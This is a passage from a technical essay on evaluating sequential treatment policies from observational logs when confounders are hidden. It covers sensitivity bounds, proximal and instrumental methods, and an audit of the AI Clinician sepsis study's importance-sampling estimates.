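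He also compared his bounds with those of Namkoong and colleagues. To make this possible, he allowed confounding only in the first decision.

| Task | Decisions | Behaviour policy's value | Estimate ignoring confounding | Lower bound, hidden variable may persist | Lower bound, memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 5 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Graph | 4 | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
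| Mountain Car | 20 | −18.2 | −15.7 | −64.5 | −16.0 |
| Grid | 8 | −0.50 | −0.36 | −2.39 | −0.41 |

The memoryless bound confirms the improvement in three tasks, while Namkoong and colleagues' bound does so only in the graph task. Bruns-Smith concludes that evaluation is highly sensitive to persistent confounders even when they affect a single decision. However, the methods differ in more than their assumptions about persistence. Each defines $\Gamma$ differently and uses its true value in each task. Bruns-Smith also tried giving both methods the same number, which favours Namkoong and colleagues' method. Its bounds improved in the toy and graph tasks but remained unusable in the other two. The memoryless method also fits a Markov model, while Namkoong and colleagues' method multiplies importance weights over all later decisions. Those weights probably explain part of the very low figure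 for Mountain Car, which has 19 later decisions. The table therefore shows the combined benefit of several assumptions, and an analyst who cannot defend all of them should not expect the narrower range.

### Longer horizons

Bruns-Smith modified the graph and grid tasks so that they never end, then calculated bounds for horizons of 1 to 200 steps, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a new confounder drawn at every step. The gap between the lower bound and the unconfounded value grew with the horizon for each $\Gamma$ tested (1.5, 2 and 10), and was largest at 10. The bounds become exact as the horizon grows, so looser bounds do not explain the growing gap. Assuming a smaller $\Gamma$ therefore narrows the range much more over a long horizon than over a short one.

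The growth also depends on the dynamics. For a simple linear system, Bruns-Smith and Zhou bound the gap between the ordinary and worst-case values by a multiple of $\log\Gamma$. That multiple grows linearly with the horizon if the system is stable and exponentially if it is unstable, as the errors of a fitted linear model do. Raising $\Gamma$ from 2 to 4 doubles the bound at any horizon, while lengthening the horizon of an unstable system can multiply it many times.

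For processes with no end, Kallus and Zhou bound the long-run average reward. They use the ratio of how often the evaluation policy visits each state to how often the behaviour policy does. Given a candidate set of ratios, a linear program checks whether any behaviour probabilities within the cap would make those ratios consistent with the logs. The range of values over all candidates that pass is sharp. But searching the candidates is a hard nonconvex problem, and an exact reformulation grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, so they use a gradient method whose range may be too narrow. In a two-state random walk with a true $\Gamma$ of 3, their bounds at $\Gamma=3$ contained the true value for every set of transition probabilities they tried.

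At the same $\Gamma$, these bounds were much looser than Bruns-Smith's at 200 steps. He suggests that this is because the long-run average is more sensitive to confounding than the discounted sum.

Kallus and Zhou require a memoryless confounder to have the same ratio of visits to each recorded state for every hidden value, and they say a fixed trait can meet this condition. A trait that affects both treatment and response will usually violate it, because changing the policy alters patients' courses differently depending on the trait. Bruns-Smith and Zhou later took the stricter view that a lasting trait is memoryless only if the recorded state contains good enough substitutes for it.

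### Larger problems and confidence intervals

Solving a linear program for every state and action is impossible when the state consists of dozens of continuous measurements. Bruns-Smith and Zhou use a formula for the program's solution, which turns it into a version of FQE. With $\alpha$ for the smallest allowed weight, the worst-case average is

$$\alpha\times(\text{logged average})+(1-\alpha)\times\big(\text{average of the worst }\tfrac{1}{1+\Gamma}\text{ of outcomes}\big)$$

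In the hospital example with $\Gamma=2$, $\alpha$ is 0.75 and the worst third of outcomes contains all the failures, so survival within that third is $1-0.08\times3=0.76$. The formula gives $0.75\times0.92+0.25\times0.76=0.88$, the same value as the linear program.

At each step, the analyst first estimates the cut-off for the worst outcomes and then runs a regression. Errors in the cut-off would bias the bound, so Bruns-Smith and Zhou add a correction that ensures small errors barely affect it. They tested the correction in a simulated policy-learning problem with 25 recorded variables and four decisions. At $\Gamma=5.25$, it reduced the mean squared error of the estimated worst-case value from 11 to 0.56. At $\Gamma=15$, where the calculation depends on the worst sixteenth of outcomes, it reduced the error from 433 to 2.7.

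Their method requires the recorded states to be Markov. To check this, they test whether adding one more past step to the state improves predictions of the next state. When the test finds no significant gain, its confidence limits still show how large an undetected gain could be. If the states are not Markov, adding history may fix the problem, but each added step weakens overlap.

A bound calculated from finite data has its own sampling error, so reporting it without a confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, provide such intervals for memoryless confounders. Their estimator combines the worst-case value function, the cut-offs and how often the worst-case process visits each state. Like double reinforcement learning, it works even when the estimates of these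 inputs converge slowly, and it has the smallest possible variance in large samples. If the analyst estimates some of the inputs wrongly, the bounds may be wider than necessary but remain valid.

Bennett and colleagues cap the transitions, so that the true and logged probabilities of any next state differ by a factor of at most $\Lambda$. This makes the bounds sharp for any number of actions. But the two caps are not interchangeable, since $\Lambda=2$ allows a failure rate of 0.16 in the hospital and $\Gamma=2$ allows 0.12. Bruns-Smith and Zhou object that people have no plausible way to choose a cap on transitions but may know something about how clinicians made decisions. An analyst can get around this by choosing $\Gamma$ first and converting it to $\Lambda$. When $\Gamma=2$, the weights in the hospital lie between 0.75 and 1.5, so $\Lambda=1.5$ covers them all, though this slightly widens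 the range on the favourable side.

For a single decision, *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives formulas for the sharp bounds and an efficient way to estimate them. Jin and colleagues do similar work and argue that earlier, looser bounds made policies too cautious. They also bound the improvement over a reference policy directly. Comparing one policy's lowest value with another's highest can be too pessimistic, because the two extremes may require different hidden variables.

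Work on problems with several decisions is less complete. In *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects*, Shen, Bacak and Kennedy (2026) study policies that multiply the existing odds of treatment by a chosen factor. They find that the logs determine sharp bounds for time-varying treatments, but that nobody has yet established a practical estimator. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) derives sharp bounds without $\Gamma$, using assumptions about when confounding can occur. This suits an analyst who knows more about the timing of a hidden influence than about its strength.

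### Choosing and defending Γ

An analyst cannot estimate $\Gamma$ from the logs and has to argue for a plausible range. A common approach is to see how much the recorded variables influence the choice of action. The analyst estimates the odds of each action with the full state, estimates them again with one variable left out, and takes the ratio of the two estimates. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give the example of a clinical dataset in which smoking has the strongest influence on treatment, with a ratio of 3. An analyst who doubts that any unrecorded variable influences treatment more than smoking does could then defend $\Gamma=3$.

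In the HIV trial from the first section, people who were untreated at first had a 0.7 probability of getting the second treatment. Among those with a high CD4 count, the probability was 0.4. The corresponding odds are 2.33 and 0.67, so leaving out the count changes the odds by a factor of 3.5. Allowing for a hidden variable as influential as the CD4 count would therefore require $\Gamma=3.5$ on Tan's scale.

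This method can mislead when two recorded variables carry nearly the same information, because leaving out either one changes little and both appear unimportant. The largest ratio over all patients may also come from a few badly estimated probabilities, which is why Bruns-Smith and Zhou also allow a lower quantile. The comparison is weakest where clinicians rely most on what they see at the bedside, because the recorded variables are then a poor guide to the strength of the unrecorded ones.

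Jin and colleagues had a better reference for choosing $\Gamma$ in their job-training study, because a lottery decided eligibility. The lottery gives separate limits on the programme's effect that hold even if motivated people were more likely to enrol. The researchers chose the smallest $\Gamma$ at which their lower bound no longer exceeded the lottery's lower limit. Few logs include such an experiment, but even a small one can show that a proposed $\Gamma$ is too low.

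Analysts who report the design sensitivity don't have to assume one strength of confounding, but readers still have to judge whether confounding at the reported level is plausible. Analysts should therefore state which scale they use, which decisions may be confounded and whether the hidden variable may persist across decisions. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends a related summary, the E-value, to treatments that change over time.

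### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Critics of bounding under persistent confounding say the ranges are too wide to support any decision. Kallus and Zhou warn that allowing for arbitrary confounders that change over time may require bounds that are "exponentially conservative", and Bruns-Smith calls the existing bounds for persistent confounders too conservative for practical use. One reply is that a wide range can accurately reflect how little can be learned from the logs, and that a narrower one would be falsely precise.

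The no-state example can test both positions, because its sharp bounds are easy to calculate even though the hidden variable affects every decision. The estimate for "always choose 1" over ten decisions was 0.970, from the episodes with action 1 throughout. Consider all the episodes with action 1 up to some point. Some continue with action 1 and others switch. On Rosenbaum's scale, the odds of a good outcome under "always choose 1" can differ between these two groups by a factor of at most $\Gamma$. If $n$ is the logged share that continues and $L'$ is the lowest possible average among them, the lowest average for both groups together is

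$$L=n\,L'+(1-n)\,\frac{L'}{L'+\Gamma\,(1-L')}$$

Starting from 0.970 and working back through the ten decisions gives the lower bound. Replacing $\Gamma$ with $1/\Gamma$ gives the upper bound.

| $\Gamma$ | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.999 |

The true value, 0.5, is exactly the lower end of the range computed at the true $\Gamma$, which is 2. A narrower range that excluded 0.5 would have been wrong, which supports the defenders. The range for "always choose 0" is the mirror image, so "always choose 1" appears better at every $\Gamma$ below 2, although the two policies are equally good. A design sensitivity of 2 is less reassuring than it might sound, because here a hidden variable can reach it by moving the probability of an action only from 0.41 to 0.59 at each decision.

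Critics are right that crude methods can make the bounds much too wide. Widening each of the ten importance weights separately by a factor of 2 would put the lower bound at $0.970/2^{10}$, or about 0.001. Almost all of the gap between 0.001 and 0.50 comes from the method rather than the logs. Nobody has an efficient general method for finding the sharp range in problems with states, several actions and policies that depend on observations, so an analyst with a very wide range often cannot tell how much of the width comes from the method.

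But even sharp bounds widen as the number of confounded decisions grows. In logs from the same process, the lower bound at $\Gamma=3$ is 0.45 for one decision, 0.29 for five and 0.15 for ten. Assuming a memoryless confounder would narrow the range, but if that assumption is false, the range may exclude the true value, as in the example where the hidden variable changed permanently.

Even a wide range may show that a policy is safe enough for a small trial, or that an apparent improvement could be due entirely to confounding. Kallus and Zhou recommend using their bounds to decide whether to investigate further, collect more data or run a randomised trial, not to replace any of these steps. When a dataset fails their Markov test and lasting traits are the main worry, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their own method. They recommend measuring more about the patients or using methods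 that model the hidden state explicitly.

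## Recovering the value with extra information about the hidden variable

Bounds on a policy's value stay wide however many episodes the analyst collects, because more episodes of the same kind don't add information about the hidden variable. With the right extra information, the analyst can estimate a single value instead of a range.

The simplest addition to the log is the probability with which the decision-maker took each action, given everything they knew at the time. If the log in the shock example included this probability for each patient, the analyst could weight the treated patients correctly and get the true failure rate of 0.10. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) cites a result by Chandak and co-authors that this works under very general confounding. Software can record the probability each time it acts, even if it doesn't store the features it used.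 Clinicians can't report such a probability, so analysts of medical records need other information.

### Two noisy measurements of the shock

Suppose the records contain two imperfect signs of the shock. A nurse writes a comment, $Z$, before the clinicians decide. Someone also draws blood before the decision, but the result, $W$, comes back afterwards. Each is positive for 80% of patients with the shock and 20% of those without it. The 3,000 treated patients look like this:

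| Nurse's comment | Treated patients | Positive blood tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 1,800 | 480 | 96 |
| positive | 1,200 | 720 | 144 |

Adjusting for the blood test like any other recorded variable raises the estimated failure rate from 0.08 to 0.087, and adjusting for both signs raises it to 0.090. The true rate is 0.10. Some confounding remains because neither sign is perfectly accurate.

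Proximal causal inference uses the two signs differently. It looks for a bridge function $h(W)$ whose average, for each value of the hidden variable, equals the failure rate under treatment:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(W)\mid U=u]=m(\text{treat},u)$$

The analyst can't solve this directly, because $U$ is hidden. But if the comment is related to the blood test and the outcome only through the shock, the average of $h(W)$ must also match the failure rate among treated patients with each kind of comment. That gives two equations in recorded quantities:

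$$\begin{pmatrix}0.733&0.267\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}h(0)\\h(1)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.053\\0.12\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the matrix gives the shares of negative and positive blood tests for one kind of comment. Inverting the matrix gives $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=0.2$. Half of all 6,000 patients have a positive test, so the estimated failure rate if everyone were treated is $0.5\times0+0.5\times0.2=0.10$, which is correct. The calculation doesn't require knowing who had the shock or how accurate either sign is.

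The method requires that the blood test does not influence the clinicians' decision and that the comment does not influence the outcome, except through the shock or the treatment. The signs must also have at least as many possible values as the hidden variable. An analyst can check that the matrix is invertible by seeing whether the comment predicts the blood test among treated patients. The analyst can't confirm the other conditions from the logs, but if there are more than two signs, different pairs should give the same answer when the conditions hold.

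### When the measurements are weak

The same estimate can be written as the logged failure rate plus a correction:

$$0.08+\frac{0.12-0.053}{0.6-0.267}\times(0.5-0.4)=0.10$$

The fraction compares how strongly the comment predicts failure with how strongly it predicts the blood test result. Its denominator, 0.333, is also the determinant of the matrix. The last bracket is the difference in positive tests between all patients and treated patients.

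If each sign were positive for 55% of patients with the shock and 45% of those without it, the denominator would be 0.0089. Its standard error would be about 0.018 with 3,000 treated patients, so the estimate would be negative nearly a third of the time. An analyst would need roughly 45 times as many patients to get the same precision as with the accurate signs.

Weak signs also magnify the error from wrong assumptions, and more data can't fix that error. Suppose whatever prompts a positive comment also directly raises the risk of failure by 0.02. The true failure rate under treatment is then 0.11. The estimate is 0.114 with the accurate signs and 0.147 with the weak ones, whose error is nearly twice the error from ignoring the shock.

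### Proxies over many decisions

Tennenholtz and colleagues showed that a sequence of observations can supply both measurements. If the hidden state lasts from one step to the next, the current and previous observations are two noisy measurements of it. Their formula multiplies one inverted matrix per step along each possible sequence of observations and actions, then adds the results.

When states and observations are binary, the matrices can be inverted if the previous observation predicts the current one, whichever action follows. This condition fails when the hidden state is drawn independently at each step, so the formula suits confounders that persist over time. The formula also needs an observation from before the first decision, and it assumes that the decision-maker acts on the hidden state, not on the recorded observation. A second version separates a recorded state, which clinicians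 may use, from independent signs of the hidden variable. Its matrices need only as many rows and columns as the hidden variable has values.

They tested the second version on a simulated doctor whose mood and impression of the patient are hidden but leave traces in written notes. The simulation had four decisions and ten million episodes. In a typical setting, the formula's estimates stayed accurate as confounding grew, while importance sampling became increasingly biased and eventually ranked the worse policy first. They also searched for unfavourable settings. In one, nearly singular matrices made the estimates much more variable when confounding was strong. In another, importance sampling was unbiased despite the confounding.

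Ten million episodes is a lot of data for four decisions. With two possible observations and two actions at each decision, four decisions allow 256 sequences and ten allow more than a million. Bennett and Kallus rewrote the formula as an average that also works for continuous measurements, but the average is over every way of combining steps from different episodes, which gives $10^{12}$ combinations for 1,000 episodes of four steps.

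They therefore proposed treating each decision as its own proximal problem, nested inside the next, with a pair of proxies at every step. The value then becomes an average over logged episodes, and they prove that their estimator has the smallest possible variance in large samples under suitable conditions. One is that the estimates of the bridge functions converge quickly enough, which is hard to guarantee when the proxies are continuous and the equations are nearly singular.

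Miao, Qi and Zhang (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models*, studied that problem with a method that resembles FQE. Starting from $v_{H+1}=0$ and working backwards, it solves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_t(W_t,S_t,A_t)-R_t-v_{t+1}(W_{t+1},S_{t+1})\;\big|\;Z_t,S_t,A_t\big]=0$$

and sets $v_t(w,s)=\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\,q_t(w,s,a)$. The estimated value is the average of $v_1(W_1,S_1)$. Here the clinicians may use both the recorded state $S_t$ and the hidden variable, and $Z_t$ can simply be the history before step $t$.

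Each equation requires an inversion, and the result is used in the next equation. Suppose a hidden trait lasts throughout a stay and its proxies are equally accurate every hour. At each step, the method multiplies the previous correction by how strongly $Z$ predicts the next $W$ divided by how strongly it predicts the current one. The true ratio is 1. If sampling error made it 1.25 every time, then after ten steps the correction for the last reward would be $1.25^{10}$, or about 9.3, times its correct size.

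Miao and colleagues separate this carried-over error, which multiplies at each step, from the new errors made at each inversion, which only add up. They prove that the total error grows polynomially with the horizon under conditions that limit the multiplication. The new errors can still be large when the proxies are weak.

### Using the future as a measurement

Later observations can also serve as measurements of a hidden state. Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022) use them this way in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, but they assume sequential ignorability, which rules out hidden confounding. They aim instead to handle a hidden state without the exponentially growing weights that come from using the whole history as the state.

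A future-dependent value function $g$ takes the logged observations and actions from step $t$ onwards, $F_t$, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[g(F_t)\mid U_t=u]=V_t^{\pi_e}(u)$$

where $U_t$ is the full hidden state. This looks like a bridge equation, and past observations play the role of $Z$. But existing bridge functions require that the observations have no direct effect on the actions, whereas here the decision-maker acts on the observations and not on the hidden state. An analyst therefore has to know which of these the decision-maker used before choosing a method.

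The error can still be large when the formula has no cumulative weights. Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*, note that one valid $g$ is the product of the future reward and all the future importance weights, and this product can be exponentially large. They give two conditions under which a smaller $g$ exists and the error grows polynomially. The logged futures must distinguish the hidden states well enough to recover their values, and the logged histories must cover the mix of hidden states that the new policy would encounter. If both conditions hold with fixed constants, the error bound grows with $H^2$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes.

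This result is for policies that use only the current observation. For policies that use the history, Zhang and Jiang (2025) prove in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* that similar conditions aren't enough for any method, such as importance sampling or FQE, that looks up the new policy's choices only on logged histories. Fitting a complete model by maximum likelihood avoids the problem if the current observation is informative about the hidden state, or if the behaviour policy ignores history. They leave open the case where neither is true.

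*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) settles the case of history-dependent logging with an example of two corridors that look identical. The first move leads to one of them, but which one is unknown. The new policy then goes straight on, while the logging policy often passes through gates that put it in a known corridor, which erases the effect of the first move. Only episodes in which the logging policy passes through no gate are informative, and their share falls by a third with each extra step.

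Even the best possible estimator then needs 43 logged episodes at a horizon of 4 and 143,982 at a horizon of 24 to be right 90% of the time. Seven new episodes collected under the policy being evaluated would be enough at any horizon. This example is a worst case. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) shows that the exponential growth can be avoided under smoothness conditions, including cases where the past quickly loses its influence on the process and the policies.

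### Instruments

An instrument is a recorded variable that affects the action, is unrelated to the hidden variable, and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose two teams alternate at random in the hospital. One treats 70% of its patients and the other 30%, and they are equally wary of treating patients with the shock. Untreated patients have a failure rate of 0.064 without the shock and 0.184 with it, so treatment lowers the risk by 0.024 in both cases.

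The logs show failure rates of 0.08 with treatment and 0.144 without it, which exaggerates the benefit. The teams' overall failure rates are 0.1072 and 0.1168. Dividing their difference by the 0.4 difference in treatment rates gives the true effect:

$$\frac{0.1072-0.1168}{0.7-0.3}=-0.024$$

Treating the remaining 30% of the first team's patients would therefore lower its failure rate to $0.1072-0.3\times0.024=0.10$.

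An analyst can check that the teams treat at different rates and that their patients have similar recorded characteristics, but can't tell from the logs whether one team also gives better care in other ways. If better care lowered the first team's failure rate by another 0.01, the estimated effect would be $-0.049$, about double the true one. The method also needs an assumption about how the treatment effect or the teams' influence varies between patients. Without one, it may measure the effect only on patients whose treatment depended on the team.

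When there are several decisions, the instrument has to vary at each one. If the same team stays with a patient throughout, comparing teams shows the combined effect of all their choices but not the separate effect of each.

### Recorded mediators

A mediator is a recorded step through which the action has its whole effect. Suppose "treatment" means ordering a drug. When clinicians order the drug, 80% of patients receive it. When they don't, 20% still receive it under a standing protocol. Receiving the drug lowers the risk of failure by 0.04, and the shock doesn't affect who receives it once the order is known.

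The effect of the order on delivery is then unconfounded. The analyst finds the effect of delivery on failure by comparing patients with the same order and averaging over both orders. This gives failure rates of 0.092 with the drug and 0.132 without it. If clinicians ordered the drug for everyone, the failure rate would be $0.8\times0.092+0.2\times0.132=0.10$, which is again correct.

The method fails if the order affects the outcome other than through the drug, such as by prompting closer monitoring, or if pharmacists also notice the shock and deliver the drug faster. An analyst can look for other effects by asking how the order leads to the outcome, but usually can't confirm or rule them out from the logs. Overlap also fails if the drug reaches every patient with an order and nobody else, because then no two patients with the same order status differ in whether they received the drug.

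### What the extra information costs over many decisions

We can turn each kind of information into a weight for logged episodes. With the accurate nurse's comment, for instance, treated patients get weight 3.5 if the comment is positive and 1 if it is negative. The weighted number of failures is $144\times3.5+96=600$ per 6,000 patients, a failure rate of 0.10.

The table gives the mean squared weight for "treat everyone" when the shock and the extra information about it are redrawn every hour. Larger values mean the analyst needs more episodes.

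| Extra information | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator, as above | 2.1 | 1,900 |
| Logged probability given the shock | 2.25 | 3,300 |
| Two accurate signs (80% and 20%) | 2.75 | 25,000 |
| Instrument, as above | 12.5 | 93 billion |
| Two weak signs (55% and 45%) | 30 | 600 trillion |

All five remove the bias in principle, but the last two would be useless over ten decisions in this form. Miao and colleagues place the existing instrument and mediator methods among those that assume the confounder is drawn independently at each step, which keeps the recorded states Markov. The analyst can then correct the transition probabilities one step at a time instead of multiplying weights across the episode, but this is generally not possible when the confounder persists.

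### Sorting episodes when the hidden variable never changes

A long horizon can help if the hidden variable stays fixed, because each step gives more evidence about its value. In the example with no states and $\Gamma=2$, guessing the hidden value from the more common action would be wrong 30% of the time after 10 decisions, 4% after 100 and about 0.02% after 400. The same evidence made history-based importance sampling more biased as episodes got longer.

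Kausik and colleagues use this idea to evaluate policies. They sort episodes into groups with similar dynamics, estimate the policy's value separately in each group, and average the estimates in proportion to group size. Their Theorem 7 guarantees an accurate estimate with enough data if four conditions hold:

- The hidden variable takes a few values and never changes during an episode, and the dynamics and policies don't change over time.
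- For any two hidden values, some state and action that is common under both leads to clearly different next states.
- The logged process forgets its starting point, and episodes last several times longer than this takes. The required length also rises with the logarithm of the number of episodes.
- Each group's records cover the states and actions that the new policy would reach.

The third condition limits the method's use in medicine, where hospital stays may be short. Kausik and colleagues prove that this limit applies beyond their sorting method. When episodes are too short, two processes can produce identical records even though a policy's value differs between them by an amount proportional to the horizon.

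They tested the method on a sepsis simulator with 60 decisions per episode, where diabetes was the hidden variable. They also hid glucose levels during sorting, because these would have made diabetes easy to detect. Their method gave more accurate values than FQE on the unsorted episodes, and did better than a standard sorting algorithm started from random guesses. However, they changed the simulator so that diabetes did not affect the rewards or the starting states, to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

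An analyst can check whether the groups remain stable when the number of groups changes, and whether the recorded states are Markov within each group. If the states are not Markov, this suggests that the hidden variable changes over time or that there are too few groups.

### The two-way deconfounder

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every hidden confounder either is fixed for each person, such as education, or varies over time but is the same for everyone, such as the weather. With 1,000 people and 50 time steps, they then need to estimate 1,050 sets of hidden values, one per person and one per time step, instead of 50,000. They train a neural network to estimate these values while predicting the logged actions and what followed them, then simulate the new policy in the fitted model.

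The assumption excludes anything that varies by both person and time, such as the hourly shocks. Whether it holds also depends on how the analyst counts time. If step 1 is each patient's admission, a public holiday falls on different steps for different patients, so it is no longer a shared influence.

If the assumption holds, the part of the error bound that comes from inaccurate estimates of transitions and hidden values grows in proportion to the horizon. The method was usually the most accurate method tested in a simulation with 50 time steps, and always the most accurate in a simulation of tumour growth. The researchers then added hidden variables that differed by both patient and time. In the first simulation, the method still performed well until these variables had completely replaced the two-way confounders. In the tumour simulation, it beat the other methods only when the assumption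 held exactly.

They also applied it to 3,707 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public hospital database. Its prediction error on held-out data was 0.251, compared with 0.252 for an ordinary model that ignored confounding, a difference well within the sampling error. Both methods also ranked a policy tailored to individual patients above three cruder ones. These results are weak evidence that the method removed any confounding. Like simulating the natural course, the prediction test covers only the logged decisions, and nobody knows the true values of the four policies.

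### Combining several sites

Comparing hospitals whose clinicians have different habits can reveal confounding that one hospital's data could not reveal alone. In the earlier example of two hospitals with opposite habits, treatment C's logged success rates were 0.92 and 0.88. If the patients and treatments are the same in both places, the difference must come from confounding, and the hospital can serve as an instrument. If the clinicians had the same habits, both hospitals' data would give the same wrong success rate, and the comparison would not reveal the error.

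In practice, sites differ in their patients as well as their habits. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines data from sites that each have part of the necessary information, such as an instrument at one and proxies at another. The analyst draws a causal diagram and marks which relationships may differ between sites, then applies rules for such diagrams to check whether the unmarked relationships are enough to determine the result at the site of interest.

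For single decisions, the method reduces the problem to a set of bridge equations. For several decisions, it recovers the reward and the transition probabilities at the new site, but its guarantees assume linear functions and normally distributed noise. Liao and colleagues aim to learn a policy, so they choose the one with the best worst-case value given the remaining sampling error. If the analyst's diagram fails to mark a relationship that differs between sites, this worst-case value doesn't account for the resulting error, and more data from the wrong site won't correct it.

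Liao and colleagues also describe two 2025 methods that estimate fixed effects rather than evaluate sequences of decisions. Li and co-authors use an instrument recorded only in an auxiliary population, and Iglesias-Alonso and co-authors use proxies for a hidden confounder across several populations.

### Adding a small randomised sample

A few episodes in which the new policy makes the decisions can be more useful than a very large log. Jajoo compared seven new episodes with 143,982 logged ones in a setting without confounding. The argument for new episodes is even stronger with confounding, because the hidden variable can't influence the new policy's decisions.

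In the hospital where failure is permanent, the estimated value of treating everyone from the logs is 2.5 hours too high at a horizon of 100. Randomly assigning 60 patients to that policy would give an estimate with a standard error of about 1.2 hours, which is imprecise but enough to raise doubts about the estimate from the logs.

If the confounder is memoryless, the experiment can be much shorter. With 900 patient-hours in which treatment was assigned at random, the estimated hourly failure rate would have a standard error of 0.01, half the bias in the logs. The analyst could then use the corrected rate at every step and for any horizon. This doesn't work for a persistent confounder, because patients still alive at hour 50 under the new policy have a different mix of hidden traits from those who start treatment. Randomising single hours within ordinary care would not reproduce that mix,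 so some patients would have to follow the new policy for the whole period.

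## Auditing a finished study

Most people who have to judge an offline estimate have only the paper reporting that a learned policy beats current practice, and perhaps the code. The eight checks below are ordered roughly by effort, from the first, which needs only a description of the study, to the last, which needs new patients. If a study fails an early check, the results of later ones often cannot be interpreted.

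| Check | What a failure suggests | What passing does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Data timing and recorded variables | The state includes later information, or lacks something the clinicians acted on | That nobody acted on anything else |
| Effective sample size at each step | A few episodes determine the estimate | That those episodes are free of confounding |
| Covariate balance at each step | The action probabilities are wrong, or there are too few patients to tell | Balance in unrecorded variables |
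| Agreement between estimators | Noise, a badly fitted model or an inadequate state | That the estimators don't share a bias |
| Shortened horizons | The gain appears only where hardly any data remain | That a gain growing with the horizon is real |
| Sensitivity analysis | Modest hidden confounding could explain the gain | That the real confounding is weaker than the threshold |
| Negative controls | The method finds effects that don't exist | That the main comparison has no other confounders |
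| Comparison with a trial | Some error, of any kind | Accuracy for other policies, horizons or hospitals |

### The AI Clinician

The best-known claim to audit comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). The study used 17,083 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III to learn a policy for dosing intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps, giving at most 18 decisions per stay. A clustering algorithm used 48 recorded variables to assign each step to one of 750 states. Five dose levels for each treatment made 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise.

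Komorowski and colleagues then tested the policy on 79,073 stays in 128 other hospitals, using survival to discharge as the outcome. Weighted importance sampling put the policy's value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones. This second finding is weak evidence, because doctors depart from ordinary doses when a patient is doing unusually badly, so almost any policy that recommends ordinary doses would show the same pattern.

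### Timing and recorded variables

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* gives readers three questions to ask, including whether the AI had all the variables that influenced the decisions (Gottesman and colleagues, 2019). An auditor can check this by listing what the clinician could have known at each decision and comparing the list with the variables in the state.

The AI Clinician's state includes some laboratory results that the doctors did not yet have, as Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge, because the database dates results by the sample's collection time. The state also lacks whatever the doctors saw at the bedside and did not record.

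Averaging data over four-hour steps can also hide a confounder that was recorded. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describe a patient whose blood pressure plummets, who gets a vasopressor, and who recovers, all within one step. The summary of that step may show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, but not the fall in pressure, which prompted the treatment and also bears on survival.

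Shorter steps would help with this but lengthen the horizon, since one-hour steps would turn 18 decisions into 72. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that policies learned with one- and two-hour steps did best overall when the behaviour policy was held fixed, though the pattern changed with the learning set-up.

Exclusions need the same scrutiny. Komorowski and colleagues removed patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, because their clinicians were no longer aiming for survival. They identified these patients partly by death within 24 hours of the end of the data, after vasopressors had been stopped. The motive is sensible, but the rule removes deaths that followed stopping the drug, which may make stopping look safer than it was.

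### How many patients carry the estimate

For importance weights $w_i$, the effective sample size is

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of episodes when all weights are equal and 1 when a single episode has all the weight. An auditor should ask for its value after every decision, because it can be adequate at step 2 and far too small at step 10. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10% of the actual sample size.

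The AI Clinician recommends one action in each state, so an episode would normally count only if the doctors followed the recommendation at every step. Komorowski and colleagues softened the policy for the evaluation so that it takes the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the others 1% of the time. Every episode then gets some weight. But if the 1% is spread evenly over 24 other actions, a single disagreement still cuts an episode's weight by a factor of about 2,400, so the softening adds little information.

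The paper does not report an effective sample size, but its published values strongly suggest that it was very small. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a survivor with a full 18-step record scores $100\times0.99^{17}=84.3$, and a patient who dies scores −84.3. Hospital mortality in the test data was 16.4%, so current practice should score about $(0.836-0.164)\times84.3=56.6$, which is close to the reported 56.9. The AI policy's score of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody dies. The lower quartile of its bootstrap estimates is 84.3, exactly the score of one survivor with a full record. A handful of survivors with nearly all the weight would produce these numbers. Only the weights could confirm this, but an estimate that a change in dosing would nearly abolish deaths from sepsis was implausible enough that they should have been checked.

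A large effective sample size is not evidence against confounding. In the one-decision shock example, the effective sample size is half the data because all the treated patients have equal weight, but the estimate is still biased.

### Covariate balance over eighteen decisions

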